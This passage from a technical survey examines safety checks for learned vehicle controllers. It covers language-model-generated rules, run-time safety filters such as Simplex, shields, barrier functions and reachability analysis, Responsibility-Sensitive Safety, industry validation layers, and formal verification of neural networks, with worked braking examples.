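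Mistakes are more serious here because a wrong rule applies to every later message. If the model writes k*T < 20 where the engineer meant k*T < 2, the syntax is still valid, so the OCL tool accepts the rule and the validator then approves settings that make the car swing across its lane. Ma and colleagues report that in an earlier system, PathOCL, retrying with different parts of the metamodel raised the share of rules that compiled more than it raised the share that were correct. Someone who understands the car therefore has to read each rule, which is practical when a rule is one line long.

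A correct rule can block an invalid design. In a parking example from Petrovic and colleagues, the rules require 8.3-megapixel cameras. If an engineer adds a 2.1-megapixel camera, the OCL check fails and the workflow generates no code.

Some rules concern the order and timing of events. Petrovic and Knoll use a language model to convert safety guidelines into statements such as "e1 before e2", where e1 and e2 are events such as detecting a pedestrian and braking, or "e1 before 100", which means that e1 may take at most 100 milliseconds. An ordinary program then checks a model of the software's behaviour against these statements and sends any violation back to the language model for correction. With GPT-5, up to 100 per cent of checks and corrections succeeded in three scenarios, including one where the car accelerates despite detecting a pedestrian. With two models run locally, 80 to 90 per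 cent succeeded over ten runs.

Constrained decoding could enforce the ordering rule as the model writes. A two-state automaton would mask e2 until e1 had appeared in the list of events. Constrained decoding could not enforce the 100-millisecond requirement, because the execution time depends on the program and the hardware, and the text contains only a claim about it.

A format check also cannot verify that the model chose the right signal. Petrovic and Knoll found that GPT-5 matched events to signals from COVESA's vehicle catalogue with 100 per cent accuracy when it had 20 signals to choose from and about 90 per cent when it had 50. For signals on CAN-FD, a faster version of the CAN bus, the figures were 90 and 80 per cent. A list of permitted names would block an invented signal, but not a real signal that was wrong for the event.

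### Test configurations with no correct pedestrian scenario

In *Are requirements really all you need?*, Lebioda, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to set up simulated tests of automatic emergency braking, based on requirements from UN Regulation No. 152. The prompt contained a JSON schema for the configuration, and automated checks compared GPT-4o's configuration with the requirements. The table gives the results for the best prompt, which included worked examples.

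| Part of the configuration | Runs | Average share of checks passed | Fully correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors on the car | 50 | 99% | 80% |
| Start of a test with a slower car ahead | 20 | 95% | 65% |
| Start of a test with a crossing pedestrian | 20 | 70% | 0% |
| Expected outcome of the test | 20 | 100% | 100% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the car and the pedestrian have to reach the same point at the right moment, so GPT-4o had to write a short Python program to calculate their starting positions. It produced valid Python in 70 per cent of runs, but none of the 20 configurations was fully correct. This was a single scenario, and a method that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 20 attempts about 12 per cent of the time. GPT-4o is also an old model, so newer ones may well do better.

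In the test with a slower car ahead, the model often left out the distance for a required two-second interval, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. The schema didn't help because a starting position that is 40 m off is still a legal number. The braking system might then pass a test easier than the one in the regulation, or fail a harder one.

The results also depended on the order of the requirements. With the same requirements and schema, putting the sensor requirements in random order cut the share of fully correct outputs from 80 to 10 per cent.

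### What MILD's "constraints" field enforces

*MILD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in the car while someone is driving. One model summarises the state of the driver and the road. A second, smaller model then suggests actions, such as a larger gap to the car ahead, a warning, or a change in temperature or lighting.

Its output follows the PolicyAction schema, which has three parts: `objectives`, `constraints` and `actions`. Each action has a type, parameters, a rationale and a list of evidence. The four types are driving suggestions, messages to the driver, climate control and ambient light.

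The `constraints` part has text entries where the model records the legal regulations, vehicle limits, driver preferences and contextual evidence it consulted, but these entries do not limit anything. The entry for vehicle limits is meant to contain a limit "that has been verified", but filling it in does not trigger any verification. The model could quote the correct speed limit there, suggest a higher speed under `actions`, and still produce a valid message.

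The real checks are in a separate validator, which Wang and colleagues use mainly for training and evaluation. It assigns a severity L of 4 to a breach of traffic law, 3 to a breach of a vehicle limit, 2 for driver preferences, 1 for a conflict with the context and 0 if it finds nothing. L is the severity of the worst breach and C is the number of failed checks:

safety score = max(0, 1 − L/4 − 0.1 × min(C, 10))

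The total score is 0.5 times the safety score, plus 0.3 times the evidence score and 0.2 times the structure score. A suggestion that breaks the law has a safety score of zero but can still reach a total of 0.5 with full scores for evidence and structure. In training, the model produces two suggestions for each situation and learns to prefer the one with the higher total, even if both break a rule. The paper describes these as penalties rather than pass/fail gates, and says the validator "can be applied" to block outputs in a deployed car.

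The closest thing to a hard limit is a ban on direct throttle, brake and steering commands, which the paper says make an output invalid. The schema check alone doesn't enforce this ban. Wang and colleagues found forbidden commands in 8 to 12 per cent of the outputs that passed the check before training with the validator, and in 0.35 to 1.03 per cent afterwards. MILD updates its suggestions every two seconds, so if the lower rates held on the road, a forbidden command would appear about every three to ten minutes. It would have little direct effect, because the outputs go to the driver's display and the comfort and assistance settings, with no connection to the pedals or the steering.

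A stricter schema could turn some of these statements into limits. In one example, the driver prefers a cabin temperature of 22 to 24 °C. GPT-5 chose 26 °C and MILD chose 23 °C. If the software wrote the driver's range into the schema before each request, a decoder that supports ranges would prevent any model from choosing 26 °C. Free text is harder to restrict, and the message to the driver has to be free text to be useful.

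### Settings, commands and delay

Constrained decoding suits language models that set a few parameters of a conventional controller, as in Cui and colleagues' Lexus. If an enforced schema included the ranges they used for scoring, the model could not output values outside them. Wang and colleagues mention a similar design from 2023, LanguageMPC, in which a language model adjusts the parameter matrices of a model predictive controller. However, capping a gain such as Kp would not bound the acceleration.

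For direct commands, the schema could change with the situation. Ma and colleagues already assemble a new schema for each task from the objects and values involved. A car's software could do the same for each command. At 20 m/s and 45 m from the obstacle, the car has to brake at no less than 20² / (2 × 45) ≈ 4.4 m/s², so the software could set the minimum of `brake` to 75 per cent. The decoder could then no longer write 12, and if it started with 1, it would have to finish with 100.

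However, the model in the Lexus took 1.6 seconds on average to answer. At 20 m/s, the car covers 32 m in that time and has 13 m left. Stopping in that distance would require a deceleration of more than 15 m/s², but full braking provides only 6. The 75 per cent minimum was correct when the model started to write, but any limit that depends on speed and distance needs another check, with fresh measurements, when the command reaches the brakes.

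## The case for checking each command against the current state

An acceleration of 2 m/s² is harmless on an empty road, but it can cause a crash if there is an obstacle 45 m ahead. Full braking prevents that crash but may cause another if a lorry is close behind. Because harm depends on both the state and the action, advocates of run-time checks conclude that a fixed limit is not enough and that a program should compute U(x) from fresh measurements for every command.

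A useful U(x) has to exclude actions that lead to a state from which a collision is unavoidable, even if the collision would happen after the next command. Suppose a check only tests whether the car will hit the obstacle before the next command arrives. At 20 m/s, an acceleration of +2 m/s² for 0.5 s takes the car 10.25 m forward, so the check allows it. The car is then 34.75 m from the obstacle at 21 m/s and needs 36.75 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at almost 5 m/s even if the controller brakes fully from then on.

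### A proof by induction

Let f(x, u) be the state one control period after the controller applies action u in state x. Let S be a set of states, chosen so that the car comes to no harm in S or on the way from one state in S to the next. The check permits the actions that keep the car in S:

U(x) = {u in U : f(x, u) is in S}

The car then stays in S for ever under three conditions:

1. The car starts in S.
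2. For every state x in S, U(x) contains at least one action.
3. Every action that reaches the actuators is in U(x).

The proof is by induction. The car starts in S, by condition 1. Suppose it is still in S after n periods. A permitted action then exists, by condition 2, and the actuators receive one, by condition 3. The car is therefore in S after n + 1 periods, by the definition of U(x), so it is in S after every period.

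As with a fixed limit, the conclusion holds however the learned controller behaves, but here it also depends on f and the measurement of x being correct.

Condition 2 usually takes the most work. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, proved it for a model of an off-road vehicle that the US Army uses for research. They proved that a safe action, held for some time, leaves the vehicle in a safe state, and that every safe state has a safe action until the vehicle reaches its goal. Here "safe" means only that the vehicle can still reach the next waypoint with the right heading, within an error margin. A separate planner has to keep the waypoints away from obstacles.

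The researchers' first safe set was too conservative in practice, so they relaxed it and proved the theorems again. People can prove that a limit is strict enough, but they have to test it by driving to find out whether it is too strict for the controller.

### The limit in the braking example

In the braking example, v is the speed, d is the distance to the obstacle and T = 0.5 s is the control period. Full braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in v²/12 metres, so a natural safe set is all states with v²/12 ≤ d. If the car holds an acceleration a for one period, it covers vT + ½aT² and ends up at speed v + aT. The check therefore permits a if

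vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/12 ≤ d

A command that would stop the car within the period needs a separate formula, because the car then stays stopped rather than rolling backwards.

With v = 20 m/s and d = 45 m:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Distance in 0.5 s | Stopping distance afterwards | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 10.25 m | 36.75 m | 47.0 m | refuse |
| 0 | 10.0 m | 33.3 m | 43.3 m | permit |
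| −6 | 9.25 m | 24.1 m | 33.3 m | permit |

Substituting the numbers into the inequality and multiplying by 48 gives a² + 86a − 80 ≤ 0. The exact limit is the largest a that satisfies this, −43 + √1929 ≈ 0.92. In this state, U(x) therefore runs from −6 to about +0.92 m/s², while the data model allows everything up to +2.

Condition 2 also holds. With a = −6, the left side of the inequality becomes

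vT − 3T² + (v − 6T)²/12 = v²/12

which is at most d because the car is in S. Full braking is therefore always a permitted action.

The limit changes quickly. If the controller chooses zero acceleration, the obstacle is 35 m away half a second later and the limit has dropped to about −4.9 m/s². If it chooses the full 0.92 m/s², the car must then brake at 6 m/s² until it stops. A filter based on this set intervenes late and hard, which would be very unpleasant for passengers. The learned controller still handles smooth braking, and the filter only has to intervene when the controller fails.

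### Simplex

A designer still has to determine S and decide what happens when an action is refused. The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s by Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, is the oldest of the common solutions. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple fallback controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between the two controllers. In this design, S is the set of states from which the fallback controller alone can keep the system safe.

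If the fallback in the braking example is full braking, S is the set above. When the complex controller requests +2 m/s², the decision module switches to the fallback and the car brakes at 6 m/s², although an acceleration of 0.92 m/s² would have been acceptable. A decision module can return control to the complex controller once the state is well inside S again.

At run time, the decision module only has to test whether the next state is in S, which here means evaluating one inequality. Most of the work is done beforehand, when engineers must show that the fallback can recover from every state in S. The fallback's abilities also limit the size of S. If the fallback brakes at no more than 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the car in the example is outside S before the learned controller acts. The switch to the fallback must also happen within the control period, and the fallback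 must not cause a different accident.

### Shields from automata

A shield obtains U(x) by exhaustive search over a finite model. The designer divides the world into finitely many states, lists the states that can follow each action, and writes the safety rule as an automaton. A program deletes every state that breaks the rule, then repeatedly deletes any state in which every action could lead to a deleted state, until there are none left to delete. The remaining states form S, and the permitted actions U(x) are those that can lead only to states in S.

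For example, suppose a car moves along a row of cells at 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step it changes its speed by at most one, then moves forward by the new speed. At speed 2 with no free cells ahead, the car hits the obstacle even if it brakes to speed 1, so the program deletes this state. At speed 3 with two free cells, holding the speed causes a crash and braking leads to the state just deleted, so the program deletes this one in the next round. The program keeps speed 3 with three free cells, because braking in every step stops the car just in time. Braking is the only action the shield permits in that state.

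If other road users can move, the shield allows an action only when every possible response from them leaves the car in a state that has not been ruled out. Shields also work well for rules about order, such as "stop at the line before entering the junction", because the automaton can store whether the car has already stopped.

In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards. Their shield can either give the controller a list of permitted actions before it chooses, much like the mask in constrained decoding, or replace an unsafe action afterwards. Either way, the shield needs about as much computation at run time as a table lookup. The search beforehand takes far more, because each added variable multiplies the number of states. The finite model also has to include everything the real car can do. If a cell is 5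 m long, the list of next states has to include those a car could reach from either end of it.

### Monitors derived from proofs

Some models have infinitely many states, so a program can't search them exhaustively. Differential dynamic logic is a language for proofs about such models, which combine a control program with equations of motion. Its central expression, [α]P, means that P is true after every run of the program α. For their car with a stationary obstacle, Fulton and Platzer prove a statement of this form:

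start conditions → [(controller; disturbance; motion)*] p < o

Here p is the car's position, o is the obstacle's position, and the star means that the loop may run any number of times. The disturbance can take any value up to dmax, however unlikely. Fulton and Platzer argue that ignoring a disturbance with a probability of 5 per cent would be unsound, because it may well occur during a long drive.

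ModelPlex, the tool that converts the proven model into run-time arithmetic, produces two checks. The controller monitor tests the action. In their model the car can only accelerate at a fixed rate A or brake at a fixed rate B, and the monitor permits acceleration if

o − (p + vT + ½(A + dmax)T²) > (v + (A + dmax)T)² / (2(B − dmax))

If there is no disturbance, B = 6 and a replaces A, this is the inequality from the braking example, apart from the strict sign. A disturbance bound of 0.5 m/s² would lower that example's limit from +0.92 to about −1.2 m/s². The original monitor accepts only A and −B, so a learned controller that outputs any value between −6 and +2 would need a new model and proof.

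The model monitor tests the physics by comparing the car's new position and speed with the values the equations predict. If the controller commands braking at 6 m/s² for half a second but the car slows by only 2 m/s instead of 3, and the difference exceeds what the disturbance bound allows, the proof no longer applies to this road. A wet surface could reduce the braking this way.

Fulton and Platzer's training method, Justified Speculative Control, uses both monitors. While the observed motion matches the model's prediction, the learning algorithm can choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. When the motion doesn't match, the algorithm can choose any action. A refined version also rewards it for bringing the observed motion back toward the predicted motion, which in experiments quickly returned the system to known safe states. Removing all limits is reasonable in a simulator,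 but on a road, handing over to a fallback controller seems a better response to broken assumptions. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the guarantee is lost unless the deviation from the model is bounded.

Kopylov and colleagues consider the computing overhead of their monitor negligible. The theorem prover behind the monitor, KeYmaera X, relies on a core of only about 2,000 lines, which other researchers have formally verified, so a mistake in the proof itself is unlikely.

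The model is the weaker part. In the off-road case, it treats the vehicle as a point on flat ground and assumes that the steering angle changes instantly and that the controller can react at any moment. The safety net worked well in simulation, but the simulation made similar simplifications. Kopylov and colleagues say they still need a formal model closer to the real vehicle.

### Control barrier functions

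A control barrier function describes S with a single number. Let b(x) be positive or zero inside S and negative outside. The filter permits an action if b does not fall too fast:

rate of change of b ≥ −κ · b(x)

The constant κ is positive. When b is large, the car is well inside S and b is allowed to fall quickly. At the edge of S, b is zero and is not allowed to fall at all, so the car can't leave S.

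In many vehicle models the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026), in *PoSafeNet*, write the condition for such systems as A(x)u ≥ c(x), where A and c depend only on the state. The permitted actions then lie on one side of a line or plane. The filter takes the learned controller's action u and looks for the closest permitted action w:

minimise |w − u|² subject to A(x)w ≥ c(x)

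This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With one condition and no actuator limits there is even a formula:

w = u + max(0, c − Au) · Aᵀ / |A|²

In the braking example, b = d − v²/12 is a suitable choice. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so b changes at rate −v − va/6. At a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 45 m, b is 11.67 m. With κ = 2 per second, A = −3.33 and c = −3.33, so the condition is a ≤ 1 m/s². If the learned controller requests +2 m/s², the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1 m/s². With κ = 1 per second, the limit is −2.5 m/s², and the car starts to brake much earlier.

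The limit of 1 is slightly above the 0.92 from the exact calculation because the barrier condition assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, whereas this car holds each command for half a second. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² for that long, it needs 45.15 m in total and overshoots by 15 cm. A real filter has to add a margin for the control period or use a discrete-time version of the condition.

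The quadratic program can also have no solution. For example, one condition might require steering left to avoid a cyclist while another requires steering right to avoid the kerb. Wong and colleagues handle this by applying the conditions one after another, with the most important last. The filter then always has an output, but a later correction can undo an earlier one, so the output may violate a less important condition. Their projection formula also doesn't limit inputs to those the car can carry out, so on its own it can command braking of 9 m/s² from a car that can manage only 6.

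Wong and colleagues' guarantee depends on how the conditions meet geometrically. They designed their navigation and robot-arm tasks to satisfy this requirement. Their camera-based driving task may not satisfy it, and they say its safety guarantee should count as empirical.

### Reachability

Somebody has to find b, and for a complicated vehicle no obvious formula exists. Reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set from the model. Let h(x) be positive in a forbidden state, such as a collision, and zero or negative elsewhere. For each state, the analysis asks how bad things get if the controller acts as well as it possibly can from now on:

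B(x) = the smallest achievable value of the maximum of h over all future states

If B(x) ≤ 0, some sequence of actions avoids harm for ever, so x belongs to S. The sign convention is the opposite of the one for b. B also satisfies an equation that links neighbouring states:

B(x) = max{ h(x), min over u of B(f(x, u)) }

A program can start with B = h on a grid of states and apply this equation repeatedly until the values settle. To account for wind or other drivers, it also takes the worst case over their actions. The filter then permits u if B(f(x, u)) ≤ 0. To interfere as little as possible, a designer can let the learned controller do anything until the car reaches the edge of S.

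For the braking car, this gives v²/12 ≤ d again, so it is unnecessary. It is useful when steering and obstacles make S hard to guess, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, speed and distance need 10,000 grid points. Two position coordinates, speed and heading need 100 million, and a second car with the same four variables raises the total to 10¹⁶. With more than a few variables, engineers have to simplify the model or approximate B, often with a neural network.

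### When the barrier itself is learned

Filters based on barriers or reachability usually need the model f at run time because they must predict the next state. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a learned barrier function Q(x, u) that can remove this requirement by taking both the state and the action as inputs. The filter permits u if Q(x, u) ≤ 0, without computing f(x, u).

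If Q is exact, every state in S must have an action with Q ≤ 0, and every such action must lead back into S, as the induction requires. A neural network only approximates Q, so whether the guarantee still holds depends on how the network was trained.

In one method, the network learns from an expert controller that already keeps the car safe from some set of states. A second network, q(x), describes the safe set. Let β be a constant between 0 and 1. He and colleagues assume that, throughout that set, the learned functions miss two requirements by no more than ε:

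Q(x, expert's action) ≤ β · q(x) + ε

q(next state) ≤ Q(x, u) + ε

They then define the safe set as q(x) ≤ 2ε/(1 − β) and permit actions with Q ≤ (1 + β)ε/(1 − β). The first line implies that the expert's action passes the filter in any safe state. The second line implies that any action that passes leads to a state with q ≤ (1 + β)ε/(1 − β) + ε = 2ε/(1 − β), which is also safe. The induction therefore works with an imperfect network, provided that ε is a valid bound and that training kept a matching margin from the obstacles.

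In the experiment, ε was 0.083 at all training samples. He and colleagues extend this result to the states between samples with Hoeffding's inequality, a statistical bound, and claim "high confidence" rather than certainty. Even that claim seems too strong, because the inequality assumes independent random samples, and the samples used to check the networks were also used to train them. The inequality also limits only how much of the state space may violate the requirements, so a small region of violations could remain. The proof for the expert-guided barrier is therefore valid if its condition holds, but the evidence that the condition holds is statistical.

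The other main method trains Q by reinforcement learning on the reachability equation. It needs no expert and produced a larger safe set, but He et al. state that it has no formal guarantee. The learning error may in principle grow without bound, and the proof requires β below 1, whereas the reachability equation corresponds to β = 1.

Their statistical comparison used the reinforcement-learning version in a simulation of a small vehicle among four obstacles. The table shows the share of 141 runs that satisfied all constraints. The filter in the middle column used a learned model of the vehicle and a separately learned barrier.

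| Controller | No filter | Filter with learned model | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers to the goal, ignores obstacles | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Steers to the goal, with repulsion from obstacles | 82% | 81% | 100% |
| Neural network, no penalty for violations | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| Neural network, trained with a penalty | 82% | 89% | 100% |

These are large improvements, but every run started inside the learned safe set, where a valid barrier with a working solver would succeed every time. In the 96 per cent result, five runs broke a constraint. Even 141 successes in 141 runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 2 per cent, which is far too high for a car.

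The control period was 50 milliseconds. The state-action filter took 2.2 to 2.6 milliseconds per action on average, while model predictive control took 17 to 81. Model predictive control also satisfied the constraints in every run with its two longer planning horizons, so the learned filter's advantages were that it was faster and needed no model. Collecting the training data inevitably involves breaking the constraints, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real car. He et al. leave the gap between simulator and real car for later work.

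### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A fixed obstacle is simpler than another driver. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, applies similar reasoning to traffic. It sets out what a car may assume about other road users and how much distance it needs under those assumptions. For a car that follows another, the minimum distance is

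d_min = max{ 0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max) }

The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a_max for its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min. The formula is the distance the rear car covers minus the distance the front car covers.

With v_r = 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a_max = 2 m/s² and b_min = 6 m/s², the RSS minimum distance to a stationary object is 47.0 m. This equals the total for an acceleration of +2 m/s² in the braking example, because RSS uses the worst-case acceleration during the response time, whatever the controller has requested. At 45 m, the car is already too close and RSS requires it to brake once the response time is over, while the earlier check would still allow gentle acceleration. If the object is instead a car moving at 20 m/s in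 the same direction that can brake at 8 m/s², the minimum distance falls to 22 m.

RSS has further rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with a limited view. Checking them takes little computation, just a few formulas for each nearby road user. The claim is that a car which follows the rules will not cause a crash as long as other drivers stay within the assumed limits, though another driver can still run into it. The minimum distance depends on the chosen numbers. If the car in front could brake at only 6 m/s², for example, the distance would be about 14 m instead of 22 m.

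Mobileye describes RSS as structured logic that encodes core safety principles within a system that otherwise makes heavy use of AI. The formula needs correct distances and speeds from perception, and Mobileye measures the mean time between failures separately for perception and driving policy. For perception, it counts only errors that inevitably lead to a crash. A perfect RSS check would improve only the driving-policy figure.

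### ASTM F3269

ASTM International published an aviation standard for this kind of architecture, F3269, in 2017. It first covered unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way, and ASTM widened it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. The standard's term for this approach is run-time assurance.

The standard surrounds the complex function, which may be a learned controller, with simpler parts. An input manager checks the data that the monitor needs. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with limits engineers defined in advance. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch disconnects the complex function and activates a recovery function, such as a climb away from the ground. The design resembles Simplex but allows several fallbacks.

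F3269 moves the main burden of assurance from the complex function to the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions, but it does not supply U(x). An applicant still has to choose the limits and show that recovery works from every state in which the switch might act (condition 2). This is the hardest part of the argument, and adopting the architecture does not prove it. The standard applies to aircraft, so a car maker can borrow its structure but can't use it as a certificate.

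### What vehicle developers say they build

Several developers of self-driving vehicles now describe a separate check around a learned planner. The robotaxi company Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that an onboard validation layer verifies the trajectories from its generative model. A trajectory is a planned path with speeds, so each check covers several seconds of driving. The model also outputs explicit objects and road elements alongside its internal representations, partly so that such a check can use them.

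Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the layer independent and "non-negotiable", and says it tests each proposed trajectory against hard physical constraints and traffic laws. The same paragraph calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This makes the layer harder to assess, because the induction needs a checker that people can verify. If a neural network decides whether a trajectory violates a limit, somebody has to establish that network's reliability too. In the 2025 description, the component that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so the planner and the check might share a mistake about the scene. Neither post gives the constraints or the layer's intervention rate.

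Waymo has a commercial reason to stress this design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, as saying that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that turn sensor data directly into steering commands, and notes that the standards Waymo favours suit a company with its head start. But an end-to-end planner's output can still be checked separately, and NVIDIA offers both a planner of this kind and a separate check.

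In June 2026, NVIDIA described safety guardrails for AI made of deterministic, rule-based functions, such as automatic emergency braking, which customers can combine with its Alpamayo driving models. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". A diagram in the product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety system, shows an end-to-end model next to a conventional modular stack, with guardrails and anomaly detection between them. Either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan goes on to control. This is the Simplex pattern with a complete second driving system as the fallback. Such a fallback can do far more than brake, so its S could be much larger, but it is much harder to verify than a simple braking controller.

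The truck developers Aurora and Torc put more weight on written rules. Aurora calls its approach "Verifiable AI" and treats clear traffic rules as invariants that every driver must obey. Torc adds hand-coded rules to its learned modules and considers them "inherently verifiable". People can read a hand-coded rule and test whether the program follows it, but that test doesn't show whether the rule keeps the truck out of harm. For example, "never exceed the speed limit" is easy to verify, but a truck that obeys it can still reach a state from which it can no longer stop in time.

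## The case for bounding or verifying the network itself

A safety filter must replace any command it rejects, and a good substitute doesn't always exist. A car can usually brake, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A network guaranteed never to issue a forbidden command needs no intervention at run time, so it can work where no fallback exists. Engineers also know before the system is first used that the network will stay within its limits.

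Engineers can keep a network's outputs within a limit by giving it a last layer that cannot produce a forbidden value. Or they can train an ordinary network and then prove that its outputs stay within the limit for every input in a given region.

### Limits in the output layer

A squashing function, like the tanh in Zarrouki and colleagues' racing system, is enough to enforce a fixed limit. NVIDIA's steering network could end with 1/r = 0.2 · tanh(q), where q is the raw output, which would keep the command within ±0.2 for any camera image. The exception is when q is NaN, which makes the command NaN too, so a range check after the network is still worthwhile.

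A limit that depends on the state needs a layer with movable bounds. Brosowsky, in *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, proposes one called ConstraintNet. If the permitted outputs run from l to u, the layer computes

output = w₁ · l + w₂ · u

The weights w₁ and w₂ come from a softmax function, which turns any two numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, so the output is always between l and u. For several outputs, the layer takes a weighted average of the corners of the permitted region, which works for any convex region with flat sides. The network also receives the limits as an input, so it can learn to account for them.

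In the braking example, the permitted accelerations at 20 m/s and 45 m run from −6 to about +0.92 m/s². With weights of 0.12 and 0.88, the layer outputs about +0.1 m/s². If the car holds its speed for half a second, the upper limit drops to −4.9 m/s². The layer then outputs about −5.1 m/s², so the car brakes hard even though the learned part still outputs the same weights.

Brosowsky used this design for a controller that follows the vehicle ahead, and trained it with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. The permitted sets came from an extension of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's model of minimum distances. They formally rule out rear-end collisions, but this guarantee depends on correct distance measurements and on the same kind of assumptions as RSS.

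An alternative is a layer that projects a forbidden output onto the nearest permitted one, as the filters based on barrier functions do. Brosowsky compared projection with ConstraintNet on a task unrelated to driving, locating the eyes and nose in 19,961 photographs of faces. When the permitted region was a box around the face, ConstraintNet took 33 seconds, about as long as a network with no constraints, and projection took 65. With triangular regions, projection took 296 seconds. ConstraintNet was also slightly more accurate with the boxes, with a mean squared error of 11.2 against 12.0 for projection. Brosowsky suggests that projection can hinder training. If the output must not be negative, for example, projection turns every negative raw output into zero, so a small change in the weights has no effect on the output and the training algorithm can't learn from it.

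A bounded layer still needs a permitted set that isn't empty. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, the formula for the upper limit gives −8.2 m/s², which is below the lower limit of −6 m/s². The layer would then output a value between the two without indicating that the car can no longer stop in time. A separate check should test for l > u and raise an alarm.

### Proving a property of a trained network

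Many networks have no such layer, and some limits are hard to describe as a set of corners. Engineers can instead use a verifier, a program that looks for an input that makes the network break a given rule or proves that none exists.

A tiny network shows how this works:

y = relu(2x − 1) − relu(x), with x between 0 and 1

The function relu(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The true range of y is −0.5 to 0, because y falls from 0 to −0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises back to 0.

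Suppose y must never exceed 0.6. The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each quantity with its smallest and largest values. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, relu(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. So does relu(x), which puts the difference between −1 and 1. These bounds are correct but inconclusive because they allow y = 1, which no x produces. The method gets that value by combining the largest value of the first term, at x = 1, with the smallest value of the second, at x = 0.

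The verifier tightens the bounds by branching, here splitting the inputs at 0.5 and bounding each half separately. In the lower half, relu(2x − 1) is always zero, so y lies between −0.5 and 0. In the upper half, the interval bounds put y between −1 and 0.5. Since y cannot exceed 0.6 in either half, one split is enough to prove the rule, though a stricter rule needs more.

Bound propagation with straight lines gives tighter limits because it expresses each bound in terms of x. On this range, relu(x) equals x. The graph of relu(2x − 1) bends but never rises above the line x, so y is at most x − x = 0. It also never falls below the line x − 0.5, so y is at least (x − 0.5) − x = −0.5. These limits are exact and require no branching. The lower line's slope can be chosen freely, but a bad choice, such as the constant line 0, gives a lower bound of −1. Good tools therefore adjust the slopes automatically.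 In a network with many layers, the lines rarely fit this well and the tools still have to branch.

Solver-based search splits the problem by whether each relu function is on or off, instead of splitting the input range. A relu that is off outputs 0, and one that is on outputs its input. Once the solver has fixed these states, the network is linear and the solver only has to check a set of linear inequalities. Consider the rule that y is at least −0.6. If relu(2x − 1) is off, x is at most 0.5 and y = −x, so a violation would need x above 0.6. If it is on, x is at least 0.5 and y = x − 1, so a violation would need x below 0.4. Both are impossible, which proves the rule. If the rule were that y is at least −0.4, the solver would find a counterexample such as x = 0.45.

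A network with N ReLU functions can have up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for N = 300. Verifiers are practical only because they can discard most of these combinations early.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The field's classic test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks in 2017 with the Reluplex solver. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, recall that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

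The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026 there were 24, and the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent.

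The size of a network is a poor guide to what a verifier has proved about it, because the regions of input differ so much:

| Problem set | Parameters | Region of inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | ranges of five flight variables | 100% |
| cersyve, safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | all states within set bounds, 2–6 variables | 100% |
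| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing by camera | 203,000 | ranges of two state and two image variables | 100% |
| MetaRoom, recognising indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | camera movements of around 0.01 mm or a tiny rotation | 99% |
| CIFAR-100, classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | small changes to the pixels of one image | 80% |

A proof for a camera that moves by a hundredth of a millimetre is an impressive computation, but it does not cover a camera that has slipped by a whole millimetre. The 80 per cent result for CIFAR-100 is better than it looks because the organisers had removed from the set the images that a basic method could verify.

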